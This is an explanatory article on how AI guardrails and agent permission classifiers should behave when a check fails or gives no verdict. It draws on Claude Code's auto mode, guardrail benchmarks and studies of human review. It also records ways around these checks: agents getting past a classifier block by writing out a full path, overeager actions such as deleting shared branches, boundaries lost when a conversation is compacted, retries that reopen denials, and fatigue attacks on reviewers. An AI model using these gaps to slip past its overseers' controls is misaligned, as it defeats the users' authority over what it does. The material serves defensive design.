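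The same policy file gave very different results with other models:

| Model | Sensitive prompts stopped | Harmless prompts blocked | Valid JSON | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 96.5% | 3.0% | 89.9% | 0.67 s |
| Ministral 8B | 89.7% | 6.3% | 100% | 0.35 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.4% | 1.8% | 100% | 0.86 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% | 14.7% | 84.5% | 0.37 s |

Claude Haiku 4.5 always returned valid JSON but missed almost four times as many sensitive prompts as the main model. Valid JSON is therefore no evidence that the verdicts are correct, and anyone who replaces the model behind a guardrail needs to test its error rates again.

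About 40% of the test prompts were sensitive, which is probably far more than in ordinary work. If only one prompt in 100 were sensitive, about three quarters of the blocked prompts would be harmless ones blocked by mistake. The team also did no dedicated testing against attackers.

### A verdict schema with a third value

Constrained decoding can nearly eliminate unreadable verdicts. In Ayyagari's pilot, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts were unreadable when it answered in free text, but almost none were when a schema was enforced. In free text, the model sometimes repeated itself until it hit the token limit, which cut off the verdict at the end of its response. Ayyagari attributes this partly to an unusually small allowance for reasoning.

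However, like the refund record's `decision` field, a verdict limited to "allow" and "deny" forces the model to answer even when it can't tell. Suppose a customer writes "see the photo for the damage" and the shop's fraud check can't open photos. Without a constraint, the model might start its reply with "allow" 20% of the time, "deny" 10% and "I can't tell" 70%. If only the two verdicts were permitted, it would return "allow" in two thirds of runs, and the record would look like any other approval.

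The shop could use this schema instead:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "reason": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 300},
    "rule": {"enum": ["none", "fraud", "abuse", "personal_data"]},
    "verdict": {"enum": ["allow", "deny", "undetermined"]}
  },
  "required": ["reason", "rule", "verdict"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The schema allows "undetermined" but doesn't make the model choose it, so the prompt has to explain when to use it. The reason field comes before the verdict field so that the model can reason before giving a verdict, and the wrapper must still handle a record that is cut off partway.

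PolicyGuard's REVIEW value has a similar purpose. Under the policy, the model should return REVIEW when a prompt's sensitivity depends on missing context, and it counted as a block in the evaluation. Fewer than 2% of results were REVIEW. The shop should track its share of such results too, because a check that returns "undetermined" for half of all messages is of little use.

The wrapper then needs a stated response to each result:

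| Result of the fraud check | What the shop's wrapper does |
|---|---|
| "allow", with rule "none" | Continues to the fixed refund rules |
| "deny", with a named rule | Stops the refund and doesn't ask again |
| "undetermined" | Sends the case to staff |
| A contradiction, such as "allow" with rule "fraud" | Sends the case to staff |
| A timeout, an API error or an unreadable record | Tries once more, then sends the case to staff |

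### Retrying errors without reopening denials

A retry after a timeout gives a message its first verdict. A retry after a denial gives it another chance to pass. Suppose a borderline fraudulent message passes the check 10% of the time. If the service is down on the first attempt and works on the second, the message still has only a 10% chance. If the wrapper keeps asking after each denial, the chance that at least one of ten independent tries succeeds is:

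1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65, or 65%

With three tries, the chance is already 27%, though the runs may not be fully independent. A fraudster can do the same by hand if the shop lets him resubmit a denied message. A deterministic check would keep denying an identical prompt, but he could still change a word and try again.

Retrying after an error is not completely safe either, because the check may have been about to deny the message when the error occurred. Suppose a message makes the check write such a long explanation that half of its denials are cut off. The check then returns "allow" 10% of the time, "deny" 45% of the time and an unreadable answer the other 45%. Retrying until the answer is readable raises the chance of "allow" to 0.10 ÷ 0.55, or 18%. Allowing only one retry limits it to 14.5%.

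Software can fail to distinguish a denial from an error. LLPhant's *Guardrails*, the documentation of a programming library, describes an option to retry the model call automatically when a check fails. Its example checks for valid JSON, and when that check fails, the developer wants a new reply. With a safety check, a retry may produce a harmless reply, but each retry is also another chance for a harmful reply to pass the check. The gateway in WSO2's *Guardrail Error Response* reports a denial with its own status code, 446, so a wrapper can retry ordinary server errors without resubmitting denied text.

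The shop may still run the check more than once, as long as it fixes the procedure beforehand. *The Coin Flip Judge?* suggests voting over repeated trials. With a majority vote of three independent runs, a fraudulent message that passes a single run 10% of the time passes the vote only 2.8% of the time, while an honest one that passes 90% of the time passes the vote 97.2% of the time. Voting triples the cost of each check. A fraudster who forces ten separate votes would still have about a 25% chance of getting through at least once, so the shop also needs to limit denied submissions per account.

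ServiceNow, a business software company, runs a second model only when the first flags a possible threat. The second model receives the original text and the first model's assessment, with instructions to overturn that assessment only on clear evidence of a mistake. This can correct false blocks, but it can't catch threats the first model missed.

### Caching verdicts and logging reasons

The shop can also store each verdict and return it when the same message arrives again. This saves a model call and stops a fraudster from resending a message to get a new verdict. The cache should match on everything the check read, including the earlier conversation, and on the versions of the model and the policy. Otherwise the message "yes, that's right" could receive an approval stored from a conversation about a different refund. Park and colleagues recorded a hash of the policy file, a short code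 computed from its contents, which would change with any edit and could serve as the policy's version number.

Caching makes verdicts consistent but not more accurate. If a fraudulent message passes by luck, its cached approval will keep letting it through, so approvals should expire quickly and cover only the fraud check. The software must still apply the £50 limit and the other fixed rules every time. The wrapper shouldn't cache timeouts or API errors, because a two-second fault could then block a customer until the cache entry expires.

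For each check, the log should record the verdict, the rule, the reason, the number of attempts, the time taken and the versions of the model and the policy. If there was no verdict, it should record why. GOV.UK Chat keeps the details of individual model responses for 12 months, according to DSIT. Its developers can paste a guardrail's prompt into a testing tool and ask the model to explain its response. That may help them find a badly worded rule, but it produces a new explanation and sometimes a different verdict. A reason written before the original verdict is better evidence, although the model may still have been influenced by something it didn't mention.

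A reason can also repeat the secret the guardrail was meant to protect. PolicyGuard's records contain only a decision and categories such as `AUTH_SECRET`, so a company can count blocked passwords without storing another copy of them.

The user doesn't need to see everything in the log. GOV.UK Chat's designers considered telling users which rule an answer had broken, but chose one general message for the pilot. A specific message would help an honest customer rephrase a request, but it would also show a fraudster which part to change.

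## Claude Code's auto mode, which denies an action when it has no verdict

Claude Code is an Anthropic tool in which Claude models read and edit files, run commands and use the network on a programmer's computer. It checks the agent's actions, whereas PolicyGuard checks the prompts sent to a coding agent. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions other than reading. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, approves or blocks actions in the user's place. In current versions, terminal sessions start in auto mode by default.

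### Rules first, classifier last

Claude Code takes each action through these steps in order, and the first one that matches decides:

1. It applies the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an allow rule lets it run, and an ask rule brings up a prompt.
2. It approves reading, and editing files in the project's directory, without any review.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most commands and network requests.

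Suppose the shop's developer uses Claude Code to maintain the refund assistant. Edits to the payment program run at step 2. If an allow rule names `npm test`, the command for a project's tests, it runs at step 1. A command that restructures the live order database goes to the classifier, which blocks such changes by default. Claude then receives the reason for the block, usually the name of a rule, and can try something else.

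Some exceptions keep the first two steps from approving too much. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends any allow rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one that covers every Python command. Edits to certain protected files go to the classifier even if an allow rule covers them.

The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's instruction file, CLAUDE.md, but not the commands' output, so it sometimes lacks information the agent has. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent looks up the job number, the classifier's input contains a number that the user never mentioned. The classifier also blocks a command that deletes a whole directory if the directory's name is stored in a variable whose value isn't in its input. The agent can get past the block by writing out the full path.

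### How often the classifier is wrong

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and has instructions to block when in doubt. The second looks again, with step-by-step reasoning, at whatever the first has flagged. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, gives error rates on three sets of actions:

| | False blocks: 10,000 real calls by staff | Misses: 52 real overeager actions | Misses: 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
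|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is an attempt to help that goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. The second stage cuts false blocks from about 850 to 40, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

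The 17% figure is nine of 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample is small because each case requires Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to notice and label it. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing from the sample, and they may be harder to catch. Anthropic also used these 52 actions to tune the first stage, which probably makes the results look better than they would on new cases.

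In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. A user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

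Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger test from August, in which the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands and missed 11%. These commands were clearly dangerous, so they were probably easier to judge than the overeager actions. The default classifier has moved to a newer model since March, so both figures may be out of date. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

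### When the classifier gives no verdict

These rates apply only when the classifier returns a verdict. When it doesn't, Claude Code usually denies the action, but what the user sees depends on the cause. Claude Code also limits blocks to 3 in a row or 20 in total. The last column shows whether each failure counts towards those limits.

| Cause | The action | What the user sees | Counts as a block? |
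|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier is unavailable | Denied | A dim "Not run" line under the action | Not documented |
| Its reply is unreadable | Denied | The same line or an error message, with no notification | Not documented |
| A separate safety check refuses its request | Denied | An error message, with no notification | No |
| The conversation is too long for it | Denied while Claude Code shortens the conversation; if that isn't possible, the user decides | A permission prompt if the user has to decide | Not documented |

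During an outage, Claude receives a message that the classifier is temporarily unavailable, often with a cause such as "timed out", and usually retries. Anthropic's *Error reference* noted in May that reading and project edits keep working because they skip the classifier. If the shop's developer lost the classifier for an hour, Claude could still rewrite the payment program, but it couldn't run any command that needed approval.

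The word "temporarily" in the message can be misleading. Anthropic warns that on Amazon's Bedrock service, the message appears on every attempt if the customer's account has no permission to use the classifier's model. Similarly, an expired login used to make every request to the classifier fail, so auto mode denied every action it was meant to check until the login was renewed. Claude Code now renews the login and retries once.

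An unreadable reply is usually a one-off, and the next attempt tends to succeed.

A refusal by the separate safety check, a filter on Anthropic's servers, lasts longer because each request to the classifier contains much of the conversation. Suppose the developer has pasted in threatening customer messages to test the refund assistant. The filter could then refuse every later request to the classifier because they all contain those messages, even if Claude is only trying to install a software package. Claude Code tells Claude that the action has not been judged unsafe and that it should move on to other tasks. Earlier versions gave Claude the same message as when the classifier blocks an action, and counted the refusal towards the limits.

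Because these refusals are not counted, they can never reach the limit that would bring back permission prompts. The developer has to notice the problem and either switch modes or start a new conversation.

In May, Claude Code aborted an unattended run if the conversation became too long for the classifier, because the conversation could only grow. It now tries to compact the conversation by replacing older messages with a summary. If it can't, it asks the user or, in an unattended run, skips the action and carries on.

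Newer versions can also have Anthropic's server review actions while it generates Claude's response, which adds another way for a verdict to be missing. If a response finishes normally with no review results, Claude Code assumes that the server doesn't review the session and goes back to sending its own requests to the classifier. If the response breaks off before the results arrive, or the results are unreadable, Claude Code denies the action.

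Claude Code can also deny an action that the server has reviewed. Some users install hooks, small programs that can change an action before it runs. If a hook changes a command after the review, the verdict doesn't apply to the changed command, so Claude Code denies it and Claude has to submit the command again.

### Three blocks in a row or twenty in all

A single block doesn't end the session. If it did, false blocks would cut short most long tasks. At a false block rate of 0.4%, a session with 500 checked actions would have about an 87% chance of at least one false block if errors were independent.

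After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action. An allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the total, so the limit of 20 covers blocks spread through a long session. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the action Claude Code asks about. Users can't change either limit.

Anthropic describes the limits as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. They also catch a classifier that lacks information about the user's systems. If false blocks were independent, 20 of them would take about 5,000 actions on average, and three in a row would be extremely rare. In practice, Anthropic finds that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks this information. For example, it may block every upload to a shop's storage service if its input doesn't say that the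 service belongs to the shop.

Anthropic doesn't say whether outages count towards these limits. If they do, three failed checks in a row bring up a prompt, and the developer can approve the action by hand. If they don't, Claude could keep trying through a long outage with only a few dim lines on the screen. Under a separate rule for the server-side review, Claude Code waits before some retries and stops Claude's turn after ten responses in a row with no verdict.

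### When nobody is there to answer

Programmers can also run Claude Code unattended, for example as an overnight job started by a script. Nobody is then available to answer permission requests, but the script can name another tool to handle them.

In the design Anthropic described in March, Claude Code ended the process when an unattended run reached either limit. By September, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it skipped the action and let Claude keep working, as the current version still does. The documentation gives no reason for the change.

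Suppose the shop's overnight job is to rename a column in the order database. Claude has to edit the payment program, rename the column in the live database and push the new code to the shared server. The classifier blocks the database change, and Claude's next attempts fail too.

If the run ends there, the edited code stays on one machine and refunds keep working, but the rest of the developer's tasks for the night don't get done, perhaps because of three false blocks. If Claude had pushed the code first, ending the run would also leave the live program querying a column that doesn't exist, with nobody awake to undo the change.

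If the run continues, Claude can finish the unrelated tasks. It could also push the new code, because auto mode allows ordinary pushes by default. If the shop deploys every push automatically, refunds will fail by morning even though Claude Code blocked the dangerous step. Claude may well hold back the push because of the block, but no rule requires it to. The limits also no longer serve their original purpose of stopping an unattended agent that keeps trying to reach a forbidden result.

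Continuing therefore suits jobs made of independent tasks, but it is better to stop when each step depends on the one before. The shop can add its own stop with a hook that Anthropic provides, which runs when the classifier denies an action. The script could use the hook to record the denial and mark the job as failed. A test at the end of the job should also check the database itself, since Claude's summary might leave out a step it skipped.

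An unattended run ends with an error after the server returns ten responses in a row without a verdict, although it can continue after 20 deliberate blocks. This difference is defensible, because Claude can still do other work after a block, while a broken review prevents it from doing anything that needs approval.

### Other defaults in the same product

If auto mode is unavailable when a session starts, because an administrator has turned it off, the chosen model doesn't support it or Anthropic has suspended it, Claude Code uses Manual mode instead. A developer at the keyboard gets more prompts than expected. In an unattended run, Manual mode denies any action that would have needed a prompt, so an overnight job might do little except read files.

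Claude Code is more permissive with reports from subagents, which are further copies of Claude that the main one starts for part of a task. The classifier reviews the task before a subagent starts and can block it. Each of the subagent's actions then goes through the usual steps. At the end, the classifier reviews the work and the final report, but at this stage it can only warn:

- If it flags a problem, the main agent receives the report with a security warning at the top.
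- If the separate safety check refuses the review, the report also arrives with a security warning.
- If the classifier is unavailable, the report arrives with a note telling the main agent to verify the work before relying on it.

This check fails open. The risk is smaller than with a command, because the report is text and anything the main agent does with it goes through the usual steps. But those steps approve project edits without review, so if a subagent wrongly reports that the shop's refund limit is £500, the main agent could write that figure into the payment program, with only the warning to prevent it. Discarding the report would be safer in that case, but it would lose perhaps an hour of good work whenever the classifier was down.

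The first time Claude tries to read a file outside the project's directories, Claude Code asks the user. In an unattended run it doesn't ask, and the read goes ahead unless a setting forbids it, but a blocked command stays blocked.

Companies can route Claude Code through a gateway that caps each user's spending. According to Anthropic, the gateway blocks a request by default if it can't read its spending records.

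### Boundaries that disappear from the conversation

A developer can also set limits in plain words. If the developer writes "don't push until I've reviewed it", the classifier blocks pushes that it would normally allow. The limit stays in force until the developer lifts it in a later message, and Claude can't lift it by deciding that the review has taken place.

However, Claude Code doesn't store the boundary as a rule. The classifier rereads the conversation at every check to find it, so the boundary is lost if Claude Code compacts the conversation and the summary leaves out the message that set it. Claude Code also compacts a conversation to recover when it is too long for the classifier to return a verdict. Without the boundary, the classifier can then wrongly allow a push, and the developer sees no error because the verdict is an ordinary "allow".

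Losing an approval does less damage. By default, an approval covers one named action, such as a force-push to a particular branch. If compaction removes the approval before Claude acts, the classifier blocks the action and the developer has to approve it again.

The developer has several more durable places to put the same boundary:

| Where the boundary is | What applies it | Lost when the conversation is compacted? |
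|---|---|---|
| A message in the conversation | The classifier | Possibly |
| The project's CLAUDE.md file | Claude and the classifier | No, it is in a file |
| The classifier's `hard_deny` setting | The classifier, whatever the user asks for | No, it is in a settings file |
| A deny rule | Ordinary code, before the classifier | No, it is in a settings file |

The classifier can misread the first three because it has to interpret them. A deny rule doesn't depend on the classifier's judgement. It works during an outage and applies in every mode, including the one that skips almost all other checks. Anthropic adds that individual developers can't override the rule if an administrator puts it in the company's managed settings.

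A deny rule compares a pattern with the text of a command, so it can block pushing but can't lift the block once the developer has reviewed the code. The developer would have to remove the rule after the review. A simple pattern may also miss some of the ways to write the same command. For a branch that must not change without review, the shop can add protection on the server that holds the code, which applies however the push was written and whichever mode Claude Code is in.

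## When refusing also does harm: asking a person and emergency actions

Auto mode and PolicyGuard usually block when a check gives no verdict, in PolicyGuard's case because its developers argue that a leaked secret does far more harm than a blocked prompt. But refusing can sometimes do more harm than allowing the action, depending on how likely the action is to be harmful and how bad each kind of mistake would be. A system may also have other options, such as asking a person or taking an emergency action that somebody approved beforehand.

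### When to allow, refuse or ask

Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false block. Allowing the action costs p × M on average, because it does damage only if the action is harmful. Refusing it costs (1 − p) × F, because that does damage only if the action is harmless. Allowing is therefore cheaper when:

p × M < (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p < F ÷ (F + M)

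If a false block does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 99, the threshold is 1 ÷ 100, or 1%. At that risk, allowing and refusing the action both have an expected harm of 0.99 units.

Asking a person has a cost A, which covers the reviewer's time and the customer's wait. The reviewer may also approve some harmful actions. If the reviewer catches a share h of them:

cost of asking = A + p × (1 − h) × M

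Suppose A is 0.2 and p is still 0.01. Asking a perfect reviewer gives an expected loss of 0.20, compared with 0.99 for allowing or refusing without asking anyone. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of harmful actions, the expected loss rises to 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.864 × 99, or about 1.06, which is worse than not asking. This leaves out harmless actions that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Rejecting 3% of them would add another 0.03.

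The same costs give a range of risks within which asking is the cheapest option:

| Share of harmful actions the reviewer catches | Allow if the risk is below | Refuse if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2% | 80% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 13.6% | 1% | 1% |

Below the range, asking adds more expected loss than it prevents. Above it, the action is so likely to be harmful that refusing has a lower expected loss than asking, which takes the reviewer's time and risks a mistake. With these values, it is never worth asking a reviewer who catches less than about 20% of harmful actions, so the last row has no range. But if A were 0.05, asking the 13.6% reviewer about an action with a 1% risk would have an expected loss of 0.91, slightly less than the alternatives.

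The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p, and p can change suddenly. Suppose the shop's fraud check is down, a wrongful refund costs the shop the full amount, and refusing an honest customer costs £5 in lost goodwill. If 1% of requests are fraudulent, paying is cheaper for any refund below £495. If fraudsters caused the outage and are making half of the requests, paying is cheaper only for refunds below £5.

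### How well people review permission prompts

The 13.6% figure comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and approving it never ran anything dangerous.

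Only 143 testers rejected the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers rejected only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so adding them as a second check would have caught about 5% of its misses. Testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

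Anthropic published these results in the post that announced auto mode as the default, so it had a commercial interest in them. The design may also have favoured the classifier, because the testers had no data of their own to lose, and a developer looking at a command that would delete a live database might be more careful. The experiment measured only misses, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. In a separate comparison of real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

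Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) cites an earlier figure from the company of 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if 99% of the actions were harmless. The experiment is better evidence, since every tester should have rejected the dangerous command. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They may pay more attention to a plan than to a single command, although some probably just want a different approach.

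Independent evidence also suggests that people check actions less closely than code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The researchers recruited volunteers online and relied on self-reports, so the share among all developers may be different.

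Some approval prompts don't give the reviewer enough information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents with AI agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

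*Shall We Approve?* tested automated approvers on pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same request and the same command, but the tool behind the command was dangerous in one and harmless in the other. Approvers that relied on text blocked both versions alike. An approver that judged the command's observed effects blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions. These approvers were models, but a person who sees only the command has the same problem. The shop's staff should therefore see "Pay £80 to this customer, who has had two refunds this month" instead of `refund(5521, 8000, "broken")`, where 8000 is in pence.

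The reviewer's catch rate also depends on how often the software asks. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 questions, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further question, down to a minimum of 20%. On 125 actions, many of them ambiguous or disguised, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when the guard asked about every action, and 42% got through when it asked about 64% of them. An attacker could also exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious action among 50 routine ones. The attack succeeded 40% of the time against a guard that asked about 88% of routine actions, and never against one that asked about 26%.

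These results follow from the fatigue that Turan assumed, and no people took part. Anthropic's testers did become less careful over a session, but they missed most dangerous commands from the start, so asking them less often wouldn't have made them good reviewers.

### Safety Sentry: execute, ask or refuse

A guard that can only allow or deny actions can't single out the cases where asking a person would help. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to choose between three responses to each action an agent proposes. It executes actions with clear, limited consequences. It asks a person when an action isn't harmful in itself but has a large, irreversible effect or leaves something unclear, such as a payment with no amount or a request that matches two files. It refuses actions that no user's permission could justify, such as stealing passwords or destroying audit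 records.

The team collected 9,203 examples, each a single proposed action with the steps that led to it, and used 7,767 of them for training. About half came from agents working on real business software that the team ran itself, and the rest from five public benchmarks. Two language models labelled each example, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters.

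Safety Sentry gives a probability to each of the three responses. If "refuse" is the most likely, it refuses. Otherwise it ignores the probability of "refuse" and calculates:

q = P(execute) ÷ (P(execute) + P(ask))

The guard executes the action if q is at least as high as a threshold set by the operator, and asks a person if q is lower. Suppose the probabilities are 0.50 for "execute", 0.30 for "ask" and 0.20 for "refuse". Then q is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.30) = 0.625, so the guard asks at a threshold of 0.68 and executes at 0.50. Changing the threshold never turns a refusal into a question or an execution.

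The guard can therefore make two kinds of error between "execute" and "ask". It can ask about an action that it should simply have executed, which wastes a reviewer's attention, or it can execute one that needed a question. Chen and colleagues compared it with 18 other models, including these four:

| Model | Correct responses | Asked instead of executing | Executed instead of asking | Refused when it should |
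|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B before fine-tuning | 52.0% | 23.0% | 47.0% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 3.7% | 57.8% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% | 52.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% | 82.1% |
| Safety Sentry, threshold 0.68 | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 92.7% |

DeepSeek-V3 produced few unnecessary questions, but only because it produced few questions at all. The comparison favours Safety Sentry, which was trained on thousands of examples labelled the same way as the test, while the other models had only a written prompt. Its lead was smaller on a test of only 198 examples from an email service that the team had kept out of training, where it got 85.4% right, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. On that test, Safety Sentry produced unnecessary questions in 16.5% of the cases that it should have executed, and executed 7.7% of those that needed a question.

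The team chose a threshold of 0.68 because it minimized the sum of the two error rates on the test set. A threshold of 0.65, chosen on separate data, gave similar results. For individual services, the same method gave thresholds of 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a support-ticket system.

Minimising the sum treats the two errors as equally harmful, but they rarely are. Suppose an unnecessary question does 0.2 units of harm and failing to ask a necessary one does 1 unit on average. If q were an accurate probability that the action needs no question, the guard should execute only when (1 − q) × 1 is less than q × 0.2, or when q is above 0.83. A model's probabilities can be badly calibrated, so the shop would have to test several thresholds on its own refunds. Chen and colleagues also expect operators to need some trial and error.

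Asking a person can also leave the software without a verdict, because the reviewer may not answer. The shop could keep a refund request open overnight, but it needs a deadline, a second person to ask and a decision about what happens if neither replies. It shouldn't treat silence as approval once the deadline passes.

### Emergency actions for robots

Software can hold a refund until a person reviews it, but a robot carrying a heavy load can't always wait. If it refuses its next command, it may keep blocking a doorway or pressing an object against someone's hand. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) warns that a robot that defers to people too often can overwhelm its operators and cause delays.

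*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a failure policy for robots whose plans come from a language model. A gate checks each action against a mission that the operator has signed. Ordinary actions fail closed. The gate rejects them if, for example, the mission has expired, a field is missing, the robot's state data is out of date or the checking code crashes. It then returns a reason and may ask for clarification or a newly signed mission.

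A separate policy authorises a few emergency actions in advance. The paper's examples are stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. Each is allowed only when the robot's state meets narrow conditions, because any of them could do harm in the wrong situation. Releasing a gripper frees a trapped hand but could drop a load on someone's foot. Returning to a safe position could take the robot through a crowded corridor.

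The robot's controller must also never run a raw command from the model that has bypassed the gate, even if the gate crashes. Chepuri and Srivastava recommend making the gate a required part of the path to the motors, so that if the gate fails, the model's ordinary commands stop too.

An emergency action has to work without the part that has failed. If the robot needs the network to find its marked position, it can't go there during a network outage. Stopping may need only the brakes and a simple local controller, but it can be dangerous if the robot balances on two legs. The paper's reported tests don't cover the emergency actions, so there is no evidence yet of how well they work.

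### A driving guard with no permitted command left

A car keeps moving while its software decides what to do. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that changes an unsafe command instead of only rejecting it. A trained driving model called TFv6 proposes a steering command and a throttle or brake command. Five fixed rules then limit the car's actions, covering obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at speed. If the proposal breaks a rule, the guard replaces it with the closest command that satisfies all five.

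The rule for red lights, for example, first works out the highest speed from which the car could still stop:

safe speed = √(2 × braking rate × distance to the stop line)

If a car has 10 metres left to stop and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, its safe speed is 10 metres per second. If it is travelling at 12, the rule subtracts 12 from 10 and divides the result by a fixed scaling speed, here assumed to be 5, which gives −0.4. On a scale from −1 (full brake) to 1 (full throttle), this means the car must brake at 0.4 or harder. If the model proposes a throttle of 0.3, the guard changes it to −0.4 and leaves the steering unchanged. When the system is unsure whether the light is red, the rule applies a weaker limit instead of an abrupt stop.

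The team tested the guard in the CARLA driving simulator on 100 short routes with unfamiliar objects or layouts. They ran each route three times and compared the results with TFv6's published scores on the same routes.

| Share of routes with | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| A collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| A collision with a fixed part of the scene | 15.0% | 7.7% |
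| A collision with a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| A penalty for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The car completed 81.3% of routes cleanly, up from 70.7%, but timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. Over 300 runs, the drop in vehicle collisions amounts to about four runs, which could be chance. On familiar routes, where the model already drove well, the guard lowered the share of clean runs from 93.3% to 92.3%.

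In one case, the model planned a route into the oncoming lane and the rules left no permitted command. The guard can block a dangerous command but can't plan a different route, so it stopped the car, and the run ended in a timeout instead of a collision. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that benchmarks should treat a cautious stop and a collision as different kinds of outcome, because the usual driving score penalises both and rose by only 0.6% with the guard.

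Stopping was the better outcome in that test, but it isn't always safe. On a real road, another car could hit one that had stopped partway into the oncoming lane. The guard also depends on what the car's sensors and perception software report. If they miss a pedestrian, the rule for pedestrians applies no limit, and the guard gets no signal that a verdict is missing.

### Choosing a safe state and testing it

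The right safe state depends on what the system is doing when the check fails, how long the failure may last and which parts still work. These are some possible choices:

| Failure | What a plain refusal could do | A safer response | What must still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fraud check is down on the last day for returns | The customer loses an £80 claim | Record the time of the request and hold it for staff | The request log |
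| The payment service times out during a refund | The customer may wait for money that never left | Check whether the payment went through before trying again | The payment record |
| A robot's gate crashes while it holds a load | The robot may stay in a dangerous position | Hold the load, stop and call for help | The brakes, the gripper and an alarm |
| A car has no permitted command | The car keeps moving | Brake and warn other drivers | The brakes and hazard lights |

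Each response also needs a fallback. If the request log is down too, the shop could show the customer a telephone number and accept late claims from anyone affected by the outage. A car that has stopped in its lane may need to move again once moving is safe, so the design should include a way out of the safe state.

Testing these responses on real robots can put people at risk. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend testing mainly offline, using methods such as simulation and questions about hazardous situations, along with a limited number of trials on real hardware. They also want results separated by severity, so that many minor failures don't hide a serious one. The main difficulty is showing that a safe result in simulation will also hold in the real world.

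The shop can test more directly, because it can run a copy of its software with no real customers or money. It should switch off components one at a time and then in combination while requests are in progress, and check that the software recorded every request, made no payment twice and didn't approve anything just because a check was missing. It should also restore each component and confirm that held requests continue correctly.

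The shop can also measure how often its staff catch fraud by placing known fraudulent requests among the real ones, much as Anthropic swapped in a dangerous command. It must make sure that approving a planted request never pays out real money. A small test won't be precise. If staff caught 10 of 50 planted requests, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would run from about 11% to 33%, so the shop couldn't tell whether the rate was below the 20% needed to make asking them worthwhile in the earlier example.

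A test should also last as long as a real outage might. Suppose an outage leaves a shop's staff with 1,000 refund requests, and they can carefully review 200 a day. The last customers will wait five days, and the staff may start approving requests without reading them. The shop could instead pay refunds below a set amount automatically, up to a daily total, and hold only the larger ones for review. It would need to set both limits before the outage, using a cautious estimate of how many requests are fraudulent.
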